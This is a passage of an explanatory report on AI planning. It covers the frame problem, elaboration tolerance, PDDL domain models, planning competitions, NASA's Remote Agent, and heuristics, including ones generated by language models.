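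But circumscription allows two stories. In the expected one, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills Fred, which is an abnormal change. In the other, the gun unloads itself during the wait, which is also an abnormal change, and Fred survives. Neither story's abnormalities are a subset of the other's, so circumscription keeps both, and the program can conclude only that one of them happened.

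Yoav Shoham's fix was *chronological minimization*, which postpones abnormalities for as long as possible. The gun then stays loaded and Fred dies. In *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003), a revised version of a 1998 paper, McCarthy accepts this method for predicting the future from the present, but says it fails when the facts include something about the future. In Henry Kautz's example, a car is in the car park in the morning and gone in the evening, and postponing the abnormality implies that the thief came at the last possible moment.

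Other repairs allow a fluent to change only if an action causes the change. Reiter's axioms do this, since the axiom for `loaded` would list the actions that can unload a gun, and waiting isn't one of them. A STRIPS-style planner doesn't have this problem because it computes the next state from the action's add and delete lists instead of choosing between possible histories.

The Yale shooting problem is a reason to be careful about using defaults for the frame problem. It is less of a reason to give up on defaults for exceptions, which have become practical. In answer set programming, a kind of logic programming, an author can write that a bird flies unless there is evidence that it is a penguin, and a standard solver will draw the conclusions. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) reports experiments in which language models write and correct such rules.

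Formal defaults don't supply the exceptions themselves. Anyone who wants a robot to allow for wet floors must first know that wet floors are a problem. McCarthy conceded that even with formal defaults, a general database of common sense "still seems elusive". Whenever he and his colleagues settled on some axioms, they could think of situations where the axioms were false. These were often contrived, like his example of a bird whose feet are in concrete. A practical modeller can ignore the bird but not the wet floor, and needs more than logic to tell such cases apart.

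### Oars, an island and a missionary who walks on water

McCarthy called the property he wanted *elaboration tolerance*. He defined it as the extent to which people can conveniently modify a set of facts expressed in a formalism to allow for new phenomena or changed circumstances. The effort of making such modifications is close to the effort that matters when a planner's domain changes, whereas retargetability concerns only the goal.

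McCarthy's test case is the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, with about twenty variations. Amarel's formulation of the puzzle uses three numbers to count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The goal is to get from 331 to 000. There are only 32 combinations, so a student can write the search program as an exercise. But the choices that make the search easy also make the formulation very hard to extend. Suppose there is one oar on each bank, and two people need both oars to cross together. The three numbers can't represent where the oars are, although describing the change in English takes only one extra sentence.

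McCarthy's own version in logic does better, but not by as much as he wanted. It has an axiom that a group can cross only if it has one or two members. Suppose one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water. McCarthy can allow for this by changing the axiom to count only the group members other than Jesus. He calls this "education by brain surgery", since whoever makes the change has to find the right axiom, understand its exact form and rewrite it. He wanted a formalism where one could just add a sentence, but he didn't know how to write one that would tolerate even most of his variations.

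Rewriting a planner's model takes more work than adding to it, even when the change is small. The edit that lets Jesus walk on water in the missionaries and cannibals puzzle is only a few symbols long, but whoever makes it needs to know how the model works. Someone who adds a sentence about wet floors doesn't need to read the rest of the model. A planner whose model accepts additions is therefore much easier for people who didn't write it to adapt.

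Joakim Gustafsson and Jonas Kvarnström tried to find out how far good organization could reduce the cost. Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2004), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, borrowed the idea of classes from programming. A rowboat, for instance, is a kind of boat and inherits the rules for boats, and an author can override a rule for one class without rewriting the original. They wrote a model of the basic puzzle and then went through nineteen of McCarthy's variations. Five of them give an idea of the range:

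| Variation | What Gustafsson and Kvarnström changed |
|---|---|
| Four missionaries and four cannibals | the numbers of people |
| An island in the river | the numbers of people and one new object |
| A boat that holds three | a new class of boat with its own capacity, and a rule to replace the old limit |
| One oar on each bank | a class for oars, two oars with their positions, and one rule |
| Missionaries with food for hungry cannibals | four classes, fourteen objects, levels of hunger and food, rules for feeding and for getting hungry, and a new rule for when cannibals eat missionaries |

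The size of these edits depends as much on the original model as on the variation. Adding an island takes little work because the model already has a general class of banks, and an island is one more bank. The larger boat needs a new class only because Gustafsson and Kvarnström wrote the limit of two into a rule to see how much work it would take to undo. Adding food takes much more work because the original model only counts the people in each group, and hunger has to be tracked for each person.

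In one variation, a cannibal alone in the boat has a one-in-ten chance of stealing it. Gustafsson and Kvarnström's logic has no probabilities, so they gave the boat a number that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 every time a cannibal is alone on board. Its final value is the plan's chance of success. A similar trick might work for the wet floor, but it takes some ingenuity, and the number is an ordinary quantity in the logic, not a probability.

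The domain changes also affected other parts of the task. Gustafsson and Kvarnström originally wrote the goal as three missionaries and three cannibals on the right bank. Once some of these people belong to a separate class, the goal has to mention that class, even though the aim is still to get everyone across. The model's rules for controlling the search also had to suit each variation, so Gustafsson and Kvarnström made those rules replaceable too.

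Their results are encouraging, since they didn't have to start again for any of the nineteen variations. But they had read McCarthy's list before they began, which made it much easier to build a model that tolerates those changes. There is also no numerical measure of elaboration tolerance, and a model that handles this list well could do badly on another.

When the existing model can already express a change, a general planner can work out the consequences, and this is a large part of what general planners are good for. In one variation of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, McCarthy originally claimed that if the boat holds three, four missionaries and four cannibals can cross but five of each can't. He corrected this in 2003, after Joohyung Lee showed that five of each can. McCarthy had been writing about the puzzle for decades and still misjudged the effect of changing one number.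 A simple search program would have found the answer almost at once.

### Who decides what is relevant?

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery. It had the bomb's location in memory but never inferred that the bomb would come along.

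The designers build a new robot that works out the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off just after the robot proves that removing the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers then teach another robot to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off again while this robot sits outside the room, busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has classed as irrelevant.

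Dennett concludes that the frame problem is more than a problem of notation. Under the STRIPS rule, an author doesn't have to write that moving a wagon leaves the walls the same colour. But the rule doesn't explain how a robot could tell, without considering everything, that the bomb matters and the walls don't. McCarthy, who said he had the term "frame problem" first, was relaxed about such wider readings of it.

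Dennett's problem applies to the parcel robot. The robot spends no time on the colour of the walls because its model has no walls or colours. Whoever wrote the model decided that only rooms, a parcel and a gripper were relevant, which left the engine just twelve states to search. McCarthy draws a similar contrast between a formal scientific theory, where somebody has already decided which phenomena to take into account, and everyday life, where anything a person knows could turn out to matter.

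An engineer could answer that this is harmless as long as the domain is bounded. People who read the missionaries puzzle assume that the boat doesn't leak and that there is no bridge, because otherwise the puzzle would have included these details. A warehouse owner can similarly limit what matters by keeping the floors dry, the doors unlocked and people out of the robot's way. Someone decides once what is relevant, and that decision applies to every parcel and shelf. Dennett's robots failed because nobody had limited what could matter in the room.

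This is a good answer for tasks inside the boundary. Someone decides what is relevant once for each domain, and the owner can reuse that work for thousands of goals, although the owner has to keep paying somebody to dry the floors. It doesn't help when the next task is outside the boundary. If the warehouse robot has to take a parcel to the house across the street, then rain, kerbs and dogs all become relevant, and nothing in the old model shows that they need to be added.

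## How is the work divided between model and goal in modern planning?

The savings from reusing one domain model for thousands of warehouse parcels depend on how much work goes into the model and how many goals share it. Planning competitions provide evidence about how many goals share a model, and a 1999 experiment on a NASA spacecraft provides unusually detailed evidence about how much work goes into one.

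### Physics without advice

The briefcase example in the PDDL manual illustrates the rule that a domain file should state the "physics" and give no "advice". The physics includes the fact that a dictionary inside the briefcase moves with it. Telling a planner that it may move the briefcase to get the dictionary to the office, but not just to get the dictionary out of the house, would be advice.

Ghallab and colleagues suggested a special marker for attaching such advice to any expression. A planner that can't interpret the advice can skip it, because the action has the same conditions and effects either way, so planners with very different methods can read the same file.

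The International Planning Competition relies on this neutrality. Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues (2011) prepared the domains for the 2004 competition and describe it in *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*. Researchers enter planners that must find plans without human help, and the organizers compare how efficiently they solve a shared set of problems. Each domain has many problems, which usually differ in objects and initial states as well as goals.

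Within a single domain, the competition comes close to testing whether a planner can be retargeted with little effort, because a planner that solves several problems in the domain has reached several goals with one model. But Hoffmann and colleagues explain that organizers also want problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the planners of the day. The results therefore show that a new goal doesn't require a new model, but not that planners can reach every goal that the model's vocabulary can express.

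### How long are the files?

One way to compare the parts of a task is to count facts. For the domain model, the table below counts every fact or equality in the actions' conditions and effects. The larger parcel problem has forty rooms in a row and twenty parcels, each with its own destination.

| Task | Domain model | Initial state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel robot, three rooms, one parcel | 15 | 7 | 1 |
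| Parcel robot, forty rooms, twenty parcels | 15 | 100 | 20 |
| Briefcase example | 14 | 9 | 3 |

Most of the growth in the larger parcel problem is in the initial state, where 78 of the 100 facts record which rooms adjoin. Some applications also have large initial states. *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2017) mentions an urban traffic control project in which each scenario contains hundreds of statements about road links, junctions, traffic flows and signals. A road database or sensors could supply many of these.

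Even short files can be hard to get right. The briefcase example in the language's own manual has a model with only fourteen conditions and effects, but it still contains mistakes. It declares that `in` relates two objects, but its actions use `in` with only one. Its problem file calls the house a `place`, but the domain file uses the word `location`. A human reader can easily see what was meant, but a program that checks declarations would reject the files.

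Suppose that a domain model has length M and that people use it for n goals, each of length G. The total length is M + nG, so each goal costs:

**M/n + G**

With M = 40 and G = 1, a single goal takes 41 lines of text. If forty goals share the model, each averages 2 lines, and if four hundred share it, each averages 1.1. The same formula works if M and G are hours of labour.

The formula holds only if the model stays correct for all n goals. If changes in the domain force someone to replace the model after every ten goals, the work per goal never falls below 5. The formula also leaves out any work on a goal beyond writing it down. If someone has to check that the planner handles each new goal safely, a larger n doesn't reduce that work per goal.

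### Turning an airport into a benchmark

The organizers of earlier competitions mostly invented their domains with some real scenario in mind. Five of the seven domains in the first competition were variations on transport. For the 2004 competition, Hoffmann and colleagues started from five possible applications: directing aircraft on the ground, moving oil products through pipelines, checking safety properties of systems, restoring power after a fault, and setting up mobile phone connections.

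They describe the work as a "slow tedious" process of contacting developers, choosing domains, exploring different versions and working out how to encode them. According to an overview of the competition, *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011), devising the domains was the organizers' main effort. Both accounts are testimony from people who did the work, and neither gives the hours spent.

This testimony also concerns models that were simpler than the real applications. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the overall structure of the airport problem, but they simplified the pipeline problem so drastically that, by their own account, they could just as well have made the domain up. A model that an oil company could use would presumably take more work.

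The planners' limited languages made things harder. Eleven of the 19 systems entered could handle only STRIPS notation or slight extensions of it. In earlier competitions, organizers had dealt with this by dropping the interesting constraints. In the simplified elevator domain of 2000, for example, the planner could tell passengers when to get in and out, and could keep someone waiting at an open door if that made the plan easier.

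For 2004, Hoffmann and colleagues instead wrote programs that translated the richer models into simpler notation. Their STRIPS version of the airport has the same meaning as the original but expresses it "in a more awkward fashion". In most cases, the programs had to replace the variables in the actions with the names of particular objects to produce STRIPS. The resulting domain file fits only problems with those objects, so a different set of aircraft can require a new file even though airports still work the same way.

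This formally changes the domain but hardly alters its substance, and it takes little work because a program writes the new file. Counting edited files can therefore overstate the work a new task requires, and counting symbols can understate it.

### Remote Agent

NASA's records for Remote Agent give a better idea of how much work a model takes when mistakes matter. In May 1999, Remote Agent became the first AI agent to control a NASA spacecraft, Deep Space 1. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes three engines that each worked from a model of the spacecraft: a planner, an executive that carried out plans, and a program that diagnosed faults. Bernard and colleagues thought that future missions could reuse the engines unchanged, but that each mission would need new models and possibly new advice to guide the search.

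The goals were short. One was to spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and another was to run the ion engine for at most twelve hours. All the detail was in the models. For the first goal, the models had to specify that determining the orbit requires pictures of asteroids, that the camera has to point at an asteroid to photograph it, and that turning the spacecraft takes time. The activities in a plan also had to stay within the power available from the solar panels.

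A single domain can need several models, one for each kind of reasoning. Remote Agent had three engines, each with its own team and model, so anyone who wanted to know how it operated the camera had to talk to three people. Bernard and colleagues recommend that future teams divide the work by subsystem, so that the same people model the camera for all three engines.

Remote Agent cost $8 million over about four years, from an early prototype to the flight experiment. Bernard and colleagues don't separate the cost of the models from that of the engines, so this figure is only an upper limit on the cost of modelling.

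During the last two years of the project, developers and testers filed 233 bug reports about the planner. About 45% concerned the model, and less than 10% concerned the engine. Most of the others concerned matters such as the format of files that the components exchanged.

The engine looks less reliable in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000). The paper lists 193 bugs and assigns 57 of them, about 30%, to the engine. It has no separate category for the model, and its other categories are failures to find a plan in time, incorrect plans, and interface problems. The two lists evidently sort bugs differently, so the claim that the model caused far more trouble than the engine depends on Bernard and colleagues' classification.

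One round of 289 tests on the planner took Smith and colleagues about six weeks of work. Running the tests took a tenth of a week. About half of the effort went into updating and debugging the test cases and tools, mainly because the model, the goals or the interfaces had changed since the last round. For Remote Agent as a whole, Bernard and colleagues report that formal testing took four half-time engineers six months, or one person-year. These are some of the firmest figures available for an application of planning, but they cover testing a model, not writing one.

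The planner model's description of Deep Space 1 was fairly stable. For about a year and a half after April 1997, the team changed the model only to make the search more efficient. Much of this editing was search guidance, even though it was done in the domain model. Physics and search advice were therefore harder to separate in practice than in the PDDL manual.

### Two changes of plan

Remote Agent's goals changed twice at short notice. In March 1999, the managers of Deep Space 1 limited the ion engine to twelve hours of thrust during the experiment. They also told the team not to switch the camera off after each use, because of concerns about temperature. The team responded by shortening its six-day scenario to two days. They didn't have to edit the model to keep the camera on, because the experiment already included a simulated fault in which the camera's switch was stuck on. They left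 that fault active for the whole two days.

The shorter schedule caused more trouble. In the six-day version, the planner could use the slack between activities to avoid conflicts, but without that slack it had to undo and retry many more of its choices, and it sometimes ran out of time. Smith and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They write that the new goals exposed no new bugs, but also that the compressed schedule caused new failures to find a plan. Bernard and colleagues also give the compression as one reason for the many planning failures that appeared in the last four months of the project.

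The team redesigned the scenario to avoid the worst conflicts. They identified 25 moments at which a new plan would have a different structure, and ran 88 more tests around those moments. They concluded that the planner would fail at only about 0.5% of possible starting times, and prepared procedures in case it did. The change did not require rewriting the model, but it still took a good deal of work.

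The other change took place during the flight. On 18 May, the executive failed to switch off the ion engine because two of its processes were waiting for each other. The bug was in the executive itself and hadn't shown up in thousands of opportunities on the ground. Overnight, in about ten hours, the team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and wrote a patch for the bug. The managers refused the patch because they thought it needed more testing, but they accepted the new scenario, which achieved the remaining objectives.

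This is very good evidence that changing goals can take little work. The people responsible for the spacecraft were willing to fly new goals, but not new code, after one night's work. By contrast, the team had been unable to include late changes to the models because each change meant repeating so many tests. In some cases, they instead added an operating rule to keep the spacecraft out of the situation the model handled badly.

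The people who did this in ten hours had built the system, though. Even a short goal can take an expert to write. Bernard and colleagues call writing the list of goals a "black art" that only one or two members of the team could perform, and they wanted better tools so that ordinary mission planners could do it.

### Deciding whether a model is good enough

*Knowledge engineering for planning* is the work of acquiring, checking and maintaining domain models, choosing suitable planners for them, and combining the two in an application. McCluskey and colleagues propose five properties for judging the results. Applied to the parcel robot, they look like this:

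| Property | Meaning | How the parcel robot could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | some interpretation makes everything in the model true | `pick` requires the parcel to be both in the room and not in the room |
| Accuracy | the model's statements are true of the application | `move` ignores the locks on the doors |
| Completeness | for a given problem, the model allows all the acceptable plans and no others | there is no `unlock` action, so the robot can't plan a route through a locked door |
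| Adequacy | the language can express what the application requires | a parcel must arrive within ten minutes, but the language has no way to describe time |
| Operationality | a given planner finds an acceptable plan with the time and memory available | the planner takes too long with twenty parcels |

Completeness depends on the problem as well as the model. A model with no `unlock` action is complete for a building without locks, and it may be complete for every goal tried so far. If someone then asks for a parcel from behind a locked door, a new problem file is not enough, and the domain must change too. The n in the cost formula should therefore count only the goals for which the model is good enough, and the modelers may not know in advance which those are.

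Operationality depends on the planner and the computer, so a model can lose this property without anyone editing it. McCluskey and colleagues point out that even a new compiler version could affect it. Two of them, working on traffic control, found that a more efficient encoding let the same planner solve a wider range of problems. Even the order of items in a domain file can affect a planner's speed. A PDDL model may contain no explicit advice, but modellers can still help or hinder a planner through how they write the physics.

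People usually debug a model by running a planner on it and checking whether the plans are acceptable. Some programs explore every state reachable from a given initial state, but a large model can have far too many states for this. Each check also covers only one initial state, and a useful model has to work from many.

PDDL itself doesn't catch many mistakes, because it offers few ways to say which states are impossible. For example, the parcel robot's files allow an initial state with both `(robot-at A)` and `(robot-at B)`. Whoever wrote the model knows that the robot can't be in two rooms at once, but this knowledge isn't in the model.

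Tools for checking and organizing models exist, but they don't seem to have caught on. McCluskey and colleagues report that most teams at the 2016 competition for knowledge engineering in planning used only text editors, and that some didn't know specialist tools existed. In *A Quality Framework for Automated Planning Knowledge Models*, Vallati and McCluskey (2021) still considered model building a mainly ad hoc process. In *Knowledge engineering tools in planning*, Shah, Chrpa and colleagues describe writing a domain model for a realistic application as a complex task. These are informed judgements by people in the field, but they don't include a count of the hours a typical model takes.

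### Planning with less of a model

In *Model-Lite Planning for the Web Age Masses*, Kambhampati (2007) observes that planning researchers had concentrated on planning efficiently with ever richer models. He argues that in many domains the first bottleneck is getting a model at all, and that the burden of writing one makes planners unusable. He proposes *model-lite* planning, which reduces this burden by using incomplete models that are still changing, though the planner may be able to do less as a result.

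Kambhampati asserts that the burden is this heavy but doesn't measure it. Competition results can't refute him, because the organizers write the models before the planners receive the problems. If a potential user gives up because nobody can write a model, that failure doesn't appear in the results.

The formula gives a rough idea of when his proposal makes sense. Suppose a full model takes 40 units of work to write and a rough one takes 5, but every plan from the rough model needs an extra unit of checking and repair. With G = 1, the full model takes 40/n + 1 units per goal and the rough one takes 5/n + 2, so the full model takes less work only when more than 35 goals share it. These numbers are invented, but a full model will generally be worth writing only if enough goals share it. If a mistake could destroy a spacecraft, the extra checking would take much more than one unit, and the full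 model could be worth writing even for a few goals.

The number of goals also explains much of the difference between the competitions and the applications. Every entrant can use the same competition domain, and other researchers can reuse it for years, so the work of writing it becomes negligible per problem. Remote Agent flew only two scenarios on Deep Space 1. NASA could hope to spread the work of building the engines over later missions, but each mission would need new models.

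## Does the search engine stay the same when the task changes?

Bernard and colleagues weren't sure that Remote Agent's search advice would carry over to later missions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had a similar doubt about Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search process inside a trained system.

In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah used the example of A*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the states with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate of the remaining cost, called the heuristic. If someone replaces the goal but keeps the old heuristic, the search still heads for the old goal. Shah argued that A* heuristics are extremely specific to the setting and the goal, and that a more powerful system would presumably need even more specialized ones. Retargeting the search would then mean changing the heuristic too,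 and he didn't see how anyone would do that.

Wentworth replied that programs can generate heuristics by *relaxation*, dropping some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. If you ignore a maze's walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, so the length of that line is a usable estimate for the real maze. Wentworth added that such heuristics tend to depend on the environment rather than the goal, since straight-line distance works for any two points in the maze.

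The estimate depends on the goal, because the exit and the entrance are at different distances. Only the procedure for computing it stays the same. That is enough for retargeting, as long as running the procedure again takes little compute. Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly work this way, but he expected real systems to be much more tuned to their training domains and to rely less on search.

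Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized knowledge about winning. Suppose someone wants it to maximize pawns instead. The commenter's exact goal, the largest number of pawns the program ever has, is trivial because a player starts with eight and can't gain any, so a better test would be to keep as many as possible until move 40. The search could work as before, but Stockfish's evaluation rates positions by the chances of winning, which is no longer the goal. Its endgame tables, which give the result of perfect play when few pieces remain, would be useless. The commenter thought that finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a separate learning process.

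The example shows that guidance can depend heavily on the goal. Replacing it may mostly take computing time, though, since a program that fills endgame tables by working backwards from checkmate could also work backwards from a different final condition. Fairy-Stockfish adapts Stockfish's search to many chess variants, including games with user-defined rules, and its developers say it plays almost all of them at a very high level. In one variant, antichess, a player wins by losing all their pieces. The search carries over, but an ordinary chess evaluation would mislead it by rewarding the player for keeping pieces.

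### A robot that never leaves a room

Many planners use the *delete relaxation*, which doesn't depend on geometry. In this simplified version of the problem, actions never make facts false. After the parcel robot moves from A to B, it is in both rooms. After it picks up the parcel, it is holding the parcel, but its hand is still empty and the parcel is still on the floor.

For the goal `(at parcel A)`, a planner can compute an estimate as follows:

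1. Start with the facts that are true now: the robot is in A, the parcel is in C and the hand is empty.
2. Apply every action whose preconditions hold, and add the new facts. The robot is now in B as well as A.
3. Repeat. After the second round the robot is also in C, and after the third it holds the parcel. After the fourth the parcel is in A, because the robot never left A and can drop the parcel there.
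4. Work backwards from the goal and keep only the actions that it needs: move to B, move to C, pick up the parcel, drop it.

This relaxed plan has four steps, so the estimate is 4. The real plan has six, because the robot has to walk back. For `(at parcel B)`, the relaxed plan again has four steps and the real one has five. Nobody has to write anything new for the second goal, because the planner works backwards from a different fact.

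The calculation is quick because facts only accumulate. Actions in the parcel model can change just eight facts, so nothing new can appear after eight rounds. A planner can therefore afford to repeat the calculation for every state it considers:

| Situation | Estimate for A | Real steps for A | Estimate for B | Real steps for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in A, parcel in C | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Robot in B, parcel in C | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
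| Robot and parcel in C | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot in C, holding the parcel | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot in B, holding the parcel | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot in A, holding the parcel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The estimates are too low until the robot reaches the parcel and exact from then on. For goal A, the estimate stays at 4 while the robot walks to C, because each step towards the parcel adds a step to the way back.

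The procedure also works when the domain changes. If both doors are locked and the model includes `unlock`, the relaxed plan grows to six steps and the real plan to eight. If the goal is a red door and no action changes colours, the set of facts stops growing before it includes a red door. The planner can then rule out the goal without searching every reachable state.

So Wentworth's reply holds up well for planners. The guidance can need no editing even when the domain model does. But the planner computes its guidance from the domain model, so someone has to add the locks to the model before the estimates can take them into account.

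### Old planners in new domains

HSP, which Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner entered in the first planning competition in 1998, estimates how many steps it takes to reach each goal fact, ignoring deletes, and adds the results. Suppose the parcel robot has to fetch two parcels from C, one at a time. HSP counts the walk to C twice and estimates 8 steps. FF (short for Fast Forward), which Jörg Hoffmann entered in 2000, builds a single relaxed plan in which both parcels share the walk, and estimates 6. Both estimates are well below the real plan's 12 steps, but they can still guide a search if they rank states in a helpful order.

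Fast Downward (2004) groups facts into variables, such as the robot's location, and analyses how the variables depend on one another. LAMA (2008) combines FF's heuristic with *landmarks*, facts that every plan must make true at some point. For the parcel robot, `holding` is a landmark. Counting the remaining landmarks gives another estimate that nobody has to write for each goal.

Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Museum*, reran 29 planners from past competitions on modern computers. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per problem, in 42 domains first used between 1998 and 2018:

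| Planner | Competition year | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1998 | 37 |
| FF | 2000 | 537 |
| Fast Downward | 2004 | 379 |
| LAMA | 2008 | 644 |
| LAMA, updated | 2011 | 781 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

Of the 537 problems that FF solved, 407 come from domains that entered the competition after 2000. Lequen and colleagues patched old programs where necessary and translated some newer notation for them, but nobody gave FF any advice about these domains. This is strong evidence that a fixed engine can handle domains its author never saw. LAMA, another older planner, came fourth of 22 in the 2023 track that rewards good plans and outperformed every planner entered in the track that rewards speed.

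Some older planners still beat newer ones in particular domains. In Scanalyzer, a domain from 2008, almost no planner solves more than 20 problems, but System R, from 2000, solves all 30. SimPlanner, from 2002, solves about twice as many problems as recent planners in a satellite domain. Levitron combines two planners, and several other strong entrants are portfolios that include many search methods. These programs stay the same from task to task, but part of their generality comes from containing more than one search engine.

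The museum leaves out the SGPlan family of planners. Lequen and colleagues inspected the source code of its 2008 entry and confirmed that it relied on domain-specific knowledge, which the rules didn't allow. Competition results are good evidence of generality only if the planner's code contains no hidden knowledge of the test domains.

### What people can add

No heuristic can make planning fast for every task. Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that planning in STRIPS-like notation is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Even writing down a plan can take too long. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks is easy to describe, but its shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

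Bylander's result covers all tasks that the notation can express, but a single domain can be much easier. For example, a program can rearrange any set of stacked blocks by putting them all on the table and then building the required stacks. This takes at most twice the minimum number of moves. A general engine has to search without such domain-specific methods, so people who know the domain may be able to help it.

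In the Spanner domain, a worker walks along a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once, so the worker must collect enough of them on the way. FF's heuristic misses this constraint because it uses the delete relaxation, in which a used spanner remains usable and the worker is still in every place already visited. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, found that a simple planner using FF's heuristic solved 30 of 90 Spanner problems, the same number as with no heuristic. Spanner is an unusually bad case, since over eight domains the heuristic raised the total from 120 to 243 of 720.

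A person can easily see that the planner shouldn't leave a spanner behind until it has one for every nut. TLPlan and TALplanner let an author write such rules in logic, and they discard plans that break them. SHOP2 instead uses recipes that break a large task into smaller ones.

The planning competitions of 2000 and 2002 had separate tracks for planners with hand-written advice. TALplanner won the top prize in that track in 2000. In 2002, the organizers, Derek Long and Maria Fox, reported that TLPlan solved all 894 problems it attempted, TALplanner all 610, and SHOP2 899 of 904. Among the fully automatic planners, FF solved 237 of 284 and LPG 372 of 428. The planners didn't all attempt the same problems. Those with advice were given extra, larger problems in some domains, so if anything these success rates understate their advantage.

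These results support Shah. Specialized guidance was much better than general guidance, and experts had to write it for each domain. Some of this guidance still works when the goal changes. "Drop a parcel only at its destination" works for any destination, because the planner can read the destination from the goal. But if the robot is carrying a parcel and the new goal is only to have an empty hand, the parcel has no destination and the rule forbids the only useful action. Guidance that discards plans can therefore make an easy goal impossible, whereas a poor heuristic only wastes time, as long as the engine eventually tries everything else.

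### The same puzzle with less to search

Changing the description of a task can help as much as advice. Amarel's *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968) reformulates the missionaries and cannibals puzzle five times, each time making it easier to solve. One of its examples has nine missionaries, nine cannibals, and a boat that holds four.

The first version in formal notation names every person and has separate actions for loading, crossing and unloading. Amarel then proved that if missionaries are not outnumbered on either bank before and after a crossing, they are not outnumbered in the boat either. This let him drop the check on the boat and treat a whole crossing as one action. Even so, 18 named people and a boat can be arranged across the two banks in 524,288 ways, including unsafe arrangements.

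It doesn't matter which missionary is on which bank, so Amarel next replaced the names with the three numbers described earlier. That leaves 200 states. He also noticed that a solution run backwards, with the banks swapped, is also a solution, so a program can search for half of a solution and get the other half by symmetry.

Finally, Amarel drew the states as points on a grid. The safe states form a Z, and he found standard sequences of crossings that move along its lines or jump between them. Treating each sequence as a single action leaves at most nine states. A program can solve this version with "practically no search", and the difficulty stays about the same however many people have to cross.

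In this report's terms, Amarel changed the domain model while the task stayed the same. The actions in his last version contain most of the solution, so whoever writes the model does work that the search engine would otherwise do. He thought a program could make some of the early reformulations itself, but left open whether it could find patterns like the Z.

Much smaller changes to a model can also matter. In 2015, Mauro Vallati, Frank Hutter and colleagues had a program reorder the elements of domain models, such as the list of actions and the preconditions within each action. Reordering doesn't change what a model means, but it had a large effect on performance in tests with six planners and seven domains.

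### Guidance for less than a dollar

Experts no longer have to write each domain's guidance. Corrêa and colleagues gave language models the domain's PDDL file, two sample problems, example heuristics from two other domains and some notes about the planner. They asked for a heuristic in Python, repeated the request 25 times, ran the candidates on training problems and kept the best one. They did this once per domain and used that heuristic for every test problem.

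An educational planner written in Python solved 373 of the 720 test problems with heuristics from DeepSeek R1 and 243 with FF's heuristic. Fast Downward, which is written in much faster C++, solved 324 with its best traditional heuristic. The 25 candidate heuristics cost about 77 cents per domain, though DeepSeek's models needed five to seven hours to produce them.

In Spanner, the chosen heuristic assigns the nearest available spanner to each loose nut and adds a large penalty if there aren't enough. It solved 70 of the 90 problems, while FF solved 30. In Floortile, however, the new heuristic solved 4 problems and FF solved 10. Mistakes in these heuristics can slow the search, but they can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner still checks every action against the domain model.

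Shah was right to object that specialized guidance is often much better, but replacing it can now take almost no human labour. The new guidance may still work for only one kind of goal. The Spanner heuristic, for example, counts loose nuts, so it wouldn't help if someone only wanted a spanner carried to the gate. A user could generate another heuristic for that goal, which would again require some computing time and a few training problems.

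*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) extends the method to tasks written as ordinary program code, with a starting state, a test for the goal and a function that returns the possible next states. This code doesn't list the facts that each action deletes, so a planner can't compute the delete relaxation, which ignores those deletions, in the usual way. A language model can still read the code and write a heuristic. *LeanPlan* (2026) addresses optimal planning, where A* needs a heuristic that never overestimates, by combining generated heuristics with proofs that they meet this condition.

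The general guidance can also be improved once, for all domains. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite a heuristic while a program tested each version on ten domains. On eight domains not used in this process, the best resulting heuristic solved more problems than any of the traditional heuristics they compared it with. Each run cost about $16 to $33. Starting from a heuristic with no information worked better than starting from the FF heuristic, even when the result was a variant of FF. Gestrin and Seipp tested each heuristic alone in a plain search, whereas the best planners combine several, so it is not yet clear how much a full planner would gain.

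### Language models as the engine

A language model can also do the planning itself. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave several models the PDDL files for 360 new problems in eight domains and checked every plan with a separate program. Each model got the same general instructions for all domains and had no tools. In a second test, random strings replaced all the names in the files:

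| Planner or model | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, so this ability is recent. The language models need clusters of specialized chips, whereas the planners run on a single processor core and solve many of the problems within seconds. The language models also don't guarantee that their plans are valid, or that they will find a plan if one exists.

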